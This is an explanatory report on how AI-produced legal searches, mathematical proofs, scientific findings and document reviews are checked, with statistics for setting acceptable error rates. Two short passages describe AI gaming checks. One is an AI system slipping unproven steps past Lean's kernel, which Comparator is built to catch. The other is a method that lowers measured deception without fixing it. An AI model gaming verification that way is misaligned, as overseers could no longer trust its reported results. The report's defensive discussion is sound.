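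STARA's recall of 87% to 89% is well below the 99.5% it achieved on reports to Congress. The tasks differ, but the lower figure is probably a better guide to how it performs against a list that experts compiled by going through the law themselves. Of its 69 misses, 24 came from two questions on which the wording of state laws varies widely. Afane and colleagues think the keyword filter discarded some relevant provisions before they reached the language model. In other cases, the rule was in a regulation that the lawyers had consulted but STARA had not searched.

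The 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers used the corrected reference answers only to score STARA. Changing 135 reference answers from "no" to "yes" would raise the score of a tool that had said "yes" to those questions and lower the score of one that had said "no". Lexis+ AI missed most of the provisions the lawyers found, so its score might well fall. The fairest published comparison uses the uncorrected answers, and STARA still leads by at least 19 percentage points.

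The researchers also tested the commercial tools for consistency by asking each the same 24 questions twice, once in a survey of all states and once in surveys of three states at a time. Lexis+ AI changed its answer to 12 of the questions, so at least 12 of its 48 answers were wrong. The published accuracy rates imply exactly 12 errors, 8 in the full survey and 4 in the smaller ones. Westlaw AI gave the same answers both times, but it answered "yes" to all 24 questions and was wrong on seven.

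## What have checks of automated science found?

A lawyer can settle whether STARA was right about Michigan by reading the statute, but nobody can look up whether a new scientific result is right, and redoing the work may take as much effort as the original did. Some results are far easier to check than others. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm a good part of a 2026 discovery that settled a famous conjecture, while experts who compare two research proposals often disagree about which is better.

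### Results that carry their own check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, inputs close to that point all have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs anywhere share an output. The announced map, in three variables, meets that condition but gives the same output for different inputs.

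In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao writes out the map and the two facts that a checker has to confirm. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, and it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of these points is (1, −3/2, 13/2). There, the last of the map's three formulas, 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, matching the third coordinate of (−1/4, 0, 0). The other eight calculations for the three points take a few minutes.

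The determinant needs more algebra, because up to 1,329 terms have to cancel. (Tao's post says 1,299, but its formula gives 1,329. The slip doesn't affect the counterexample.) Computer algebra software can multiply everything out. A sceptic could also pick three whole numbers at random between 1 and a million and calculate the determinant at that point. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, its difference from −2 would be a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 18. By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, such a polynomial is zero for at most 18 in a million of these choices. A wrong formula would therefore be wrong almost everywhere, so a single random check is far more convincing here than 300 clean deeds.

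Tao calls checking the map "an extremely quick verification", but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

Few results are as easy to check as a counterexample. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Most open problems call for a proof that covers infinitely many cases, so a reader can't check the result by testing each one.

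Even when the answer is a concrete object, the program that checks it may be faulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of open problems whose solutions can all be tested by computer, such as graphs or algorithms. The organisers withdrew two of the problems in July 2026 because the checking programs might not have recognised correct solutions.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

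Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, is the nearest equivalent to a quick calculation for checking a general proof. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

An AI system under pressure to succeed might look for ways around the kernel, so Adamczewski and Bloom judged submissions with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement, compiles the submission in isolation, and checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted copy exactly. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, which also catches "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author skip a step. Finally,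 it runs the whole proof through a fresh copy of the kernel. The checkers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment. Only nine months earlier, Rute (2025) had described such tools as "at best, in beta" in a forum for Lean users.

Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing, and writes (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 and (3 − 5) + 5 = 5, not 3. An AI system could correctly disprove the formal statement even though what its author meant is true.

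Real problems are ambiguous in less obvious ways. One question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mentions the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with at least three possible meanings. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third is still open. The same agent had resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved.

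The formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so people have far less to read. One of OpenAI's October results is a 199-page paper showing that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. OpenAI published ten other results in August, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a checker has twelve statements to read for them instead of 249 pages. OpenAI's files listed the August release as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents had reviewed it.

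Someone still has to read the nine lines. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. They put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, puts it at about a third. Specialists could read all 156 short statements instead of a sample.

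Lean also doesn't guarantee correctness if its users are careless about what they formalise. According to Quanta Magazine, Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into formal proofs, but the paper was full of errors. By September, Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that this translation worked.

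### Proofs without a Lean check

Human readers have to check the rest of the October papers, and the first errors appeared almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

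Seventeen of 722 papers is 2.4%, but that figure comes from a spot-check in which readers chose which papers to open. A random audit of, say, 50 papers without a Lean proof would give an error rate, but refereeing just one might take weeks.

The withdrawals also show how an error spreads when results depend on one another. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%. A random audit that treated each paper separately would miss this dependence, so auditors should start with the papers that others cite most.

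OpenAI's next releases came with more formal checking. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (Yang [杨], 2026), OpenAI's AI proved the local smoothing conjecture on October 18. The conjecture is a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The AI completed a Lean version of the proof the next day, and OpenAI published both. A theoretical physics result announced at the same time went to a group of experts that included a Nobel laureate.

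In November OpenAI's model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The method taught in schools takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. The best possible methods take about n^2.25, which for tables with 10,000 rows means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. The preprint is 111 pages long. The result settles a question more than fifty years old and disproves the common belief that the exponent is 2 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

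Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside check of OpenAI's Lean proof. The auditors rebuilt all 592 modules and ran the proof's 95,910 declarations through two kernels written in different programming languages. Both kernels accepted every declaration. Using two kernels guards against a fault in one of them, much as N-version programming does, but both follow the same rules and would share any mistake in those rules.

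The auditors also looked at what OpenAI had not formalised. The paper contains a lower bound on the work needed to test whether all the items in a list are different. In Lean, OpenAI proved the bound only for a special kind of network, not for the ordinary circuits that most computer scientists care about, so the auditors proved the step connecting the two themselves.

*OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians recognised that bound as the solution to a problem open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed. A proof checker treats important and trivial theorems alike, so a person has to notice that a step on page 20 deserves more attention than the result in the title.

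Understanding a result also takes longer than checking it. OpenAI published its faster method for matrix multiplication in October, and within weeks Shpilka (2026) wrote *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* to explain it to other researchers.

### Seven hundred open Erdős problems

Before AI systems could routinely formalise their own proofs, experts had to grade the answers one by one. In the Google DeepMind study *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that a public database of Erdős problems listed as open. An AI verifier working in ordinary language narrowed the answers to 212 candidates, and experts graded 200 of them.

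| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as the problem intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI verifier had accepted all 200, so about two thirds of its acceptances were wrong. Experts had to read about 15 answers for each one that solved the real problem. The grades don't show how many correct answers the verifier rejected, because those would be among the answers to the other 488 problems.

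Lean alone may not catch answers like the 50 in the middle row, which contain no mathematical error but miss the point of the problem. Suppose a problem asks whether some set of numbers has a certain property, and whoever wrote it down forgot to exclude the empty set. "Yes, the empty set" is then correct but useless, and if the formal statement has the same gap, Lean's kernel will accept it. Such answers made up four in five of the 63 without a mathematical error, so a checker who tested only whether the reasoning was valid would have reported nearly five times as many solutions as there were.

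Deciding whether the 13 were new was the hardest step. According to the abstract, five seemed to be new and eight already existed in the literature, although the database still listed the problems as open. The full text moves one of the five to the second group, leaving four and nine. These revisions all reduce the number that seem new, because one old paper can refute the claim that no one has solved a problem before. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying or citing the source. They conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

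### What has happened since

That conclusion was soon outdated. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known problems. Bloom, who runs the problem database, had earlier criticised using it to measure AI progress because many of the solved problems were easy and forgotten. He and Adamczewski now call this result and two others a watershed.

They also built a fairer test. It is hard to tell from announced successes how often a system fails because, as Tao put it in a lecture they quote, "successes are announced and failures are not." Bloom therefore picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting open conjectures in advance. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to submit a Lean proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

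In extra attempts with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68. It solved two of these every time it tried, but two others only once in three attempts, so a single attempt can understate what a model can do. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total, most of it spent on the extra attempts.

Unlike in January, no expert had to grade the failed attempts, because all 66 in the main test ended without a proof that Comparator accepted. Before the test, Bloom chose the problems and reviewed the 18 formal statements that an AI system had written. Most of the other 50 statements came from an open library of formalised problems, which has human contributors.

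The test can also be too harsh. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before translating the argument, and every textbook result it uses, into Lean. Human review avoids this problem but takes considerable work. In a rival project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 experts reviewed 39 AI submissions for ten problems, with two or three referees for each. They could weigh novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, but the organisers have to repeat the whole process for every new AI system.

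The September scores were out of date within weeks. OpenAI's October model had worked on about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 results give it a success rate of roughly 9%. OpenAI counts about 63% of them as full solutions, which lowers the rate to 6%, and most of the others settle special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of using the company's most expensive chatbot. Publishing the number of attempts answers part of Tao's complaint, but Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the results.

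### Findings that depend on data

Most of science has no equivalent of Lean. An AI system that analyses blood samples may write correct code and still draw the wrong conclusion about a disease, so someone has to check each statement in its report.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that reads papers, analyses data and writes up findings over many hours. Independent scientists judged 102 statements from three of the system's reports and found 79.4% accurate. The published percentages are consistent with the counts below.

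| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | about 73% to 94% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | about 63% to 94% |
| Synthesis of several findings | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | about 34% to 80% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of statement types, so a report with more synthesis and fewer calculations would score lower even if the system were no worse at either. Readers also care most about the synthesis, since it contains the conclusion, and the checkers found more than four in ten synthesis statements wrong. The interval is wide because there were only 19 of these statements and because statements from the same report may be right or wrong together.

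Kosmos's synthesis statements may be weak partly because errors accumulate. If a conclusion needs three data analyses to be right, and each has an 85.5% chance, all three are right 0.855³ = 62.5% of the time. That is close to the 57.9% accuracy that the scientists found for synthesis statements, so Kosmos could reason perfectly from its findings and still reach many wrong conclusions. Synthesis statements may also claim more than the evidence supports. Checkers could tell these explanations apart by marking each conclusion twice, once as it stands and once assuming the findings beneath it are correct.

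AI can also look for errors in papers that people wrote. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to search published AI research for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2% with an interval of about 79% to 87%. Most of the mistakes were minor.

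The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. If its precision was the same in both years, about 3.2 and 4.9 of these were real. Estimating how many mistakes the papers contain also requires dividing by recall. The best system in Litvak's test, described earlier, caught 71% of the planted errors, and the worst caught 30%. At those rates, the 2025 papers would contain an average of about 7 or 16 mistakes. Litvak used psychology papers and different systems, so neither figure is an estimate for NeurIPS. The apparent rise since 2021 is also uncertain, because papers may have become longer, or their mistakes easier for the checker to recognise.

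Formal proof allows a more thorough search for errors where it applies. Axiom Math, a company, used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The proof checker, Lean, won't accept a proof until every gap is filled, including small ones that a reader could skim past. The search therefore has very high recall for errors that break the argument, but it won't find errors outside the proof, such as a misquoted date in the introduction.

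### Whether a new material is new

Two projects from 2023 show that even a correct measurement may not establish a discovery. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used AI to predict 2.2 million crystal structures and identified about 380,000 as the most stable. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described a robotic laboratory that tried to make 58 predicted compounds, and reported success with 41 in 17 days.

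Chemists disputed the novelty of both the predicted compounds and the robotic laboratory's products. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence of predicted compounds that were simultaneously new, credible and useful. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of the laboratory's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

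Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that the AI's predictions did not account for disorder. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and the result is frequently an alloy or mixture that chemists already know. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for about two thirds of the claimed successes. The laboratory's software, which identified products from X-ray patterns, was not reliable enough to detect this.

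The two sides were partly applying different review standards, since "new" can mean that no database lists a structure or that no chemist has made the substance. As with the Erdős problems, the system's designers could check the first automatically, but checking the second required people who knew the literature and how it can mislead. Making a predicted compound in the laboratory is good evidence that it exists, but doesn't show that nobody had made it before.

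### Judging which research is worth doing

The hardest thing to check is whether a research idea is good, since the answer may not be clear for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experts had labelled one proposal in each pair as better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

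The best model's score of 60% on 92 pairs has an interval of about 49% to 70%, so it may have done no better than chance. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test in which newer models scored near or below 50%. With so few pairs, random guessing would score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so a result slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad research. But the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement has improved along with mathematics.

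The labels limit what any model could score. If the 77% is the rate at which two equally good experts agree, and they err independently, the formula for estimating accuracy from agreement gives each expert an accuracy of about 87%. A perfect judge would then match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time. The experts may share fashions and blind spots, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy.

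AI does much better at research when it can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had AI agents work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

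The agents didn't need good taste for this because they could try a method, measure how often the model still deceived, and keep whatever worked. A person choosing between two proposals on paper gets no such feedback, and neither does a model in the TASTE test.

When agents can try many methods, a useless one may look effective by chance. Suppose a model deceives on 20% of prompts, and agents test 100 useless methods, each on a fresh set of 300 prompts. The best of them will probably appear to lower the rate to about 14%. Retesting that method on new prompts would expose the error, for the same reason that a supplier who has fixed its system needs a new audit sample. A method could also lower the measured rate without fixing the deception, for example if the model learns to avoid only the kinds of lie that the test looks for. Someone then has to judge whether the test still measures what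 people care about, much as a mathematician has to read the nine lines of a Lean statement.

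## How accurate must the work be before it is used?

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the redactions proposed by a county's AI system and find that 9 (3%) are wrong. The county still has to decide whether to make the redactions. For familiar work, it could compare that error rate with its clerks' rate, but if people have never done the job, there is no human error rate to use as a threshold.

### Substitutes for a human baseline

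The easiest comparison is with not doing the work. Before California's 2021 law, Santa Clara County received only a handful of requests to redact racial covenants, so almost any search would have led to more redactions. If the AI overlooks a covenant, the records are no worse than before, unless people stop looking because they believe the search was complete. But a wrong redaction damages a record that the county would otherwise have left alone. Comparing the AI's work with doing nothing is therefore fair only if the comparison weighs this new harm against the benefit.

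A small human pilot gives a rough baseline. If clerks read a set of deeds with 30 unlawful clauses and find 27, their recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 73% to 98%, which is too wide to show whether an AI system with 85% recall is better or worse. If one deed in a thousand has such a clause, the clerks would have to read about 30,000 deeds to come across 30. The county could put the clauses in a smaller set of deeds, but people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the pilot would overstate the clerks' recall. A pilot also measures beginners, so an AI system could beat them and still be too inaccurate to use.

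The third option is to compare the AI with a cheaper tool. On Santa Clara's test pages, a keyword search had 97.1% recall and the AI model 99.4%. If those rates held across the archive, the model would find about 200 more covenants out of 8,600, at a cost of $356 for computing plus the labour of training it. Cormack and Grossman made a similar comparison with the Redgrave documents. An older kind of machine learning, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, roughly matched the generative AI tool aiR. The older method took eight seconds to train and run, after less than an hour of preparing the documents. They couldn't compare the costs because Relativity, which sells aiR, declined to say how much use a subscription covers or what it charges for extra use.

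Comparing a tool with a cheaper one shows whether its extra accuracy is worth the extra price. Both may still be too inaccurate to use, so the county also has to consider the consequences of errors.

### Weighing right outputs against wrong ones

Let b be the benefit of a right output, c the harm from a wrong one, and p the error rate. The average value of an output that nobody reviews is

(1 − p) × b − p × c.

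This is positive only if

p < b ÷ (b + c).

If the county gains 1 point from each correct redaction and loses 19 from each wrong one, the work is worth using only when its error rate is below 1 ÷ 20 = 5%. At an error rate of 3%, the county gains 0.97 − 0.57 = 0.40 points per redaction on average, while at 8% it loses 0.60.

The rule requires only the ratio of c to b, so nobody has to put a price on a covenant. Lawyers and residents might agree that a wrong redaction does between 9 and 49 times as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the limit between 10% and 2%. The harm has to be an average that includes the worst cases. Suppose a wrong redaction usually does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. If one wrong redaction in a hundred does 2,000 times as much instead, the average harm roughly doubles and the limit falls from 5% to 2.5%.

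The county can only estimate the system's true error rate from an audit. If reviewers find 9 errors in 300 checks, the estimate is 3%, which is below the 5% limit, but the 95% upper bound is 5.2%. With 8 errors the bound would be 4.8%, so a county that applies the 5% limit to the upper bound would approve the system only if reviewers found at most 8 errors. A system with a true error rate of 3% would pass that test only 45% of the time. If reviewers checked 1,200 redactions and allowed 47 errors, the same system would pass about 97% of the time.

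The choice between the estimate and the bound depends on what a mistake would do. At a true error rate of 5.2%, the county would lose only 0.04 per redaction, far less than the 0.40 it would gain at 3%. An organisation that cares only about the average result could reasonably use the estimate. The bound makes more sense if errors are hard to undo, or if they harm people who get none of the benefit. If reviewers caught only 70% of errors, the estimate rises to 4.3% and the bound to 7.4%.

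### When reviewing every flagged item pays

Suppose reviewing one proposed redaction costs r. Without review, errors cost p × c per redaction on average, and a reviewer who catches every error avoids that cost. Review therefore pays if

p × c > r.

The table uses the same values as before, with a review cost of 0.3.

| Error rate | Value per redaction without review | Value with review | Best choice |
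|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.69 | Use without review |
| 3% | 0.40 | 0.67 | Review each one |
| 8% | −0.60 | 0.62 | Review each one |
| 75% | −14.00 | −0.05 | Don't use |

At a 3% error rate, the redactions are accurate enough to use without review, but the county does better by reviewing them. Review is the best choice for any error rate between about 1.6% and 70%. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the lower limit rises to 2.3%.

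In Santa Clara, where the law requires a lawyer to review every redaction, two of 200 sampled items were wrong. At that rate, review is worthwhile if a wrong redaction does more harm than the cost of 100 reviews. Redacting a clause that protects somebody's land could plausibly do that much harm, though the county keeps an unredacted copy and could reverse the mistake.

### Separate limits for false positives and misses

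False positives and misses need separate limits. Suppose an AI system flags 9,000 of the 10,000 unlawful clauses in a million deeds, along with 100 lawful ones. Only 0.11% of its verdicts are wrong, far below the 5% limit, but it has missed one in ten unlawful clauses.

How many misses are acceptable depends on what it costs to find more. Suppose the first search missed 1,000 clauses, and a second search by a different method would cost $5,000 and find half of them. Each clause found would cost $10, and the county should pay for the search if removing a clause is worth more than $10. If the first search had missed only 100 clauses, the same second search would find 50 at $100 each, and stopping might be reasonable.

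In an example, *AI Insights*, the British government's guidance for officials who clear out old digital files (updated in November 2025), suggests a benchmark of under 1% for valuable records that the AI labels as worthless, and perhaps 5% for worthless ones it misses. The first limit is stricter because deletion is permanent, while keeping a useless file does little harm.

If up to 1% of deleted records may be valuable, the limit implies that deleting a valuable record does 99 times as much harm as deleting a worthless one does good. The true ratio could be much higher, since deleting a worthless record mostly just saves a little storage space. In 2022 the Cabinet Office used an automated tool to review more than 5 million items and delete over 1.5 million. If 1% of those deletions were wrong, more than 15,000 valuable records would be lost.

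### Proportionality in lawsuits

American courts weigh similar costs without putting numbers on them. Federal Rule 26 entitles each side in a lawsuit to relevant evidence that is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, how much the evidence matters, and whether the burden of finding it outweighs the benefit.

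Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that no fixed recall target can be right for every case, although lawyers often assume 75% or 80%. A patent dispute over core technical documents may justify a more thorough search than a routine employment claim. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which benefits if courts judge AI tools flexibly, but the conclusion follows from the rule itself.

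A federal magistrate judge in California applied proportionality to generative AI in June 2026, in Schulte v. LinkedIn. LinkedIn had narrowed its documents with 25 keyword searches, and aiR then made the final relevance decisions, with people checking only samples. The plaintiffs wanted aiR to read all the files of 19 employees. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the judge found the request disproportionate and noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the keywords were too narrow.

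The plaintiffs also asked for the estimated rate of missed documents, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. The judge refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency. They had pointed only to the size of the document set, which ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) puts at 204,444. Arnold & Porter welcome the ruling, but it makes a deficiency harder for plaintiffs to identify, since an error rate is often the best evidence of one. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, still considers such measurements an important part of a defensible review. ComplexDiscovery points out that the order doesn't bind other courts.

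A week later, another judge in the same district approved an agreement in James v. Cerebras that did set numbers. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), reviewers must sample the documents that the AI excluded, with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and the parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant. By the usual formula, that margin requires a sample of about 2,400 documents.

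As with any elusion test, recall can vary widely under the 3% limit. In a collection of a million documents where 3% of the unflagged documents are relevant, recall is about 75% if 80,000 of 100,000 flagged documents are relevant, but only about 21% if 8,000 of 10,000 are.

### Official rules on sampling and error

Company auditors already use software to test every transaction, such as by matching each invoice to a shipping record. New American rules for this work apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the PCAOB, which regulates auditors. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that auditors who investigate flagged items must determine whether those items reveal misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls.

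Some accountants asked whether a scan of every transaction is enough evidence if it flags nothing. The regulator declined to give a general answer, but said auditors may also need to sample documents the company received from outside, such as purchase orders. This is sensible because a company that invents a sale can also invent a matching shipping record. The rules set no sample size or tolerable error rate for such scans, and they don't specifically address AI. The regulator is now asking how to update its standards for AI, according to CalCPA, an accountants' association.

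Rules for government records are more specific about sample sizes. *AI Insights* suggests checking 10% of the AI's judgements or, in a very large collection, 1,000 random ones. If the AI marks 30% of items for deletion, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 300 proposed deletions. By the rule of three, 300 is just enough to support the 1% limit if reviewers find no mistakes among them. If all 1,000 were drawn from the proposed deletions, the sample would support the limit with up to four mistakes.

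A US regulation on scanning permanent paper records, published in the eCFR, lets agencies inspect ten records or 10% of each batch, whichever is larger, or use a statistically valid plan of their own. If 1% or more fail, the agency must find the cause, correct the affected records and inspect again. In a batch of 100, a sample of ten good images is compatible with as many as 24 bad ones in the batch. An agency that applied the same percentages to AI outputs would have the same problem. Potter, who writes about archives, cites a 2024 government report in which 86% of agencies said they used the scanning standards, but only 71% had a process to validate the results.

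### Does review cancel the saving?

One objection to this checking is that people can't keep up. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray describes research by the economist Christian Catalini and colleagues, who argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to verify. If people have to review everything, AI may save little or nothing.

This is rarely a problem for searches, because people review only what the AI flags. At a minute per page, reading the 7.2 million pages that Santa Clara's system covered would take 120,000 hours. Reviewing the 8,600 deeds it flagged would take about 1,400 hours, even at ten minutes each.

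The objection is much stronger for research reports or legal drafts, where every output needs a careful reading. A random audit can show whether the outputs are accurate enough to use unreviewed, but it doesn't correct the unchecked ones. If the error rate is above b ÷ (b + c) and review costs more than the correct outputs are worth, the organisation shouldn't use the work, however little it cost to produce.

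Catalini recommends expanding automation only as fast as people can trust it, keeping records of failures, and taking responsibility for the results. He expects companies that can insure others against AI errors to profit. Liability gives whoever chooses the error rate a reason to care about the harm errors cause. But it works only if somebody discovers the error and can claim compensation, and California's law protects counties that overlook a covenant.

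### Building an error history

An organisation can start to build the missing record of past mistakes by releasing the work in stages. People might review all of the first 1,000 flagged deeds, then audit random samples as the system moves on to deeds from other decades. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing the AI's instructions on about 1,000 random documents before the full run, and auditing again at the end because the documents may have changed. In the final audit, reviewers first mark the documents without seeing the AI's answers. They then look at any disagreements and may change their marks, but they log every change so that readers can see how much the second look improved the AI's score.

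*AI Insights* advises officials to set their benchmarks before development so that the tests are objective. Ahmadia and colleagues also want criteria in advance, but they warn lawyers against committing to specific numbers, because collections are unpredictable and reaching a target may cost more than it is worth. This flexibility can be reasonable, but if a team lowers its target after every failure, it could end up accepting work of any quality. A team that lowers its target should at least publish the original figure and explain the change.

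Once people use the outputs, they need an easy way to report errors, and each report should record which version of the system was responsible. Complaints reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, but they greatly understate how many errors there are. Suppose people read half of the wrong outputs, notice the error in 40% of the ones they read, and report a quarter of the errors they notice. Only 5% of errors then lead to a complaint, so 20 complaints would mean 400 errors. Missed items are even less likely to lead to a complaint, because nobody sees them. The number of errors reported also depends on how carefully people look, as the very different rates from Californian prosecutors' offices suggest.

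Error rates therefore have to come from repeated random audits. Ahmadia and colleagues advise validating again if the model, its instructions or the documents change substantially. But two audits of 300 items each will often fail to detect a change. If the error rate rises from 3% to 5%, reviewers will find about 15 errors instead of 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A more sensitive method is to run the old and new versions on the same deeds and review only those where the verdicts differ. Suppose they differ on 20,000 of a million deeds. If the only possible verdicts are lawful and unlawful, exactly one version is right each time. Reviewers read 300 of these deeds at random, without knowing which version gave which verdict, and find the new version right on 180. The new version therefore makes about 4,000 fewer errors, with an interval of roughly 1,700 to 6,200. This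 measures only the change, so the county still needs ordinary audits to find errors both versions make.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers need more than a percentage and an interval to judge an audit. Ahmadia and colleagues give a model statement in which a random sample of 1,200 documents yields a recall of 78%, with an interval of 74% to 82%. An interval that narrow requires around 400 relevant documents in the sample. If only 1% of the collection were relevant, the sample would contain about 12. Finding 9 of those would give a similar recall of 75%, but with an interval of 43% to 95%.

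The list below combines their recommendations and the Cerebras terms with the needs of the methods described earlier.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The size of the collection, and everything left out before the AI read it | The error rates don't cover excluded items |
| The AI model, its version and its instructions | A later version may make different errors |
| The review standard, with examples of disputed cases | Another standard could give a very different rate |
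| How and when the auditors drew the sample, and from which groups | Only a random sample supports an error rate |
| The number checked and the number wrong in each group | Readers can recalculate the rates and intervals |
| Separate results for false positives and misses | They have different costs and remedies |
| Who the reviewers were, what they could see, and what share of errors they catch | Overlooked errors make the rate too low |
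| Severe errors, including those found outside the random sample | A low average can hide them |
| The limit set in advance, any change to it, and every failed audit | A team that keeps auditing until it passes may pass by luck |
| Corrections since the audit, and whether a new sample followed | The old rate may no longer apply |
| Who ran the audit and who paid for it | They may have an interest in the result |

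Lawyers may have good reason to withhold the AI's instructions, which can reveal their strategy. The parties in Cerebras agreed to disclose theirs, to the surprise of eDiscovery Today. A county that searches public deeds for unlawful clauses has no opponent, so it could publish the whole list.
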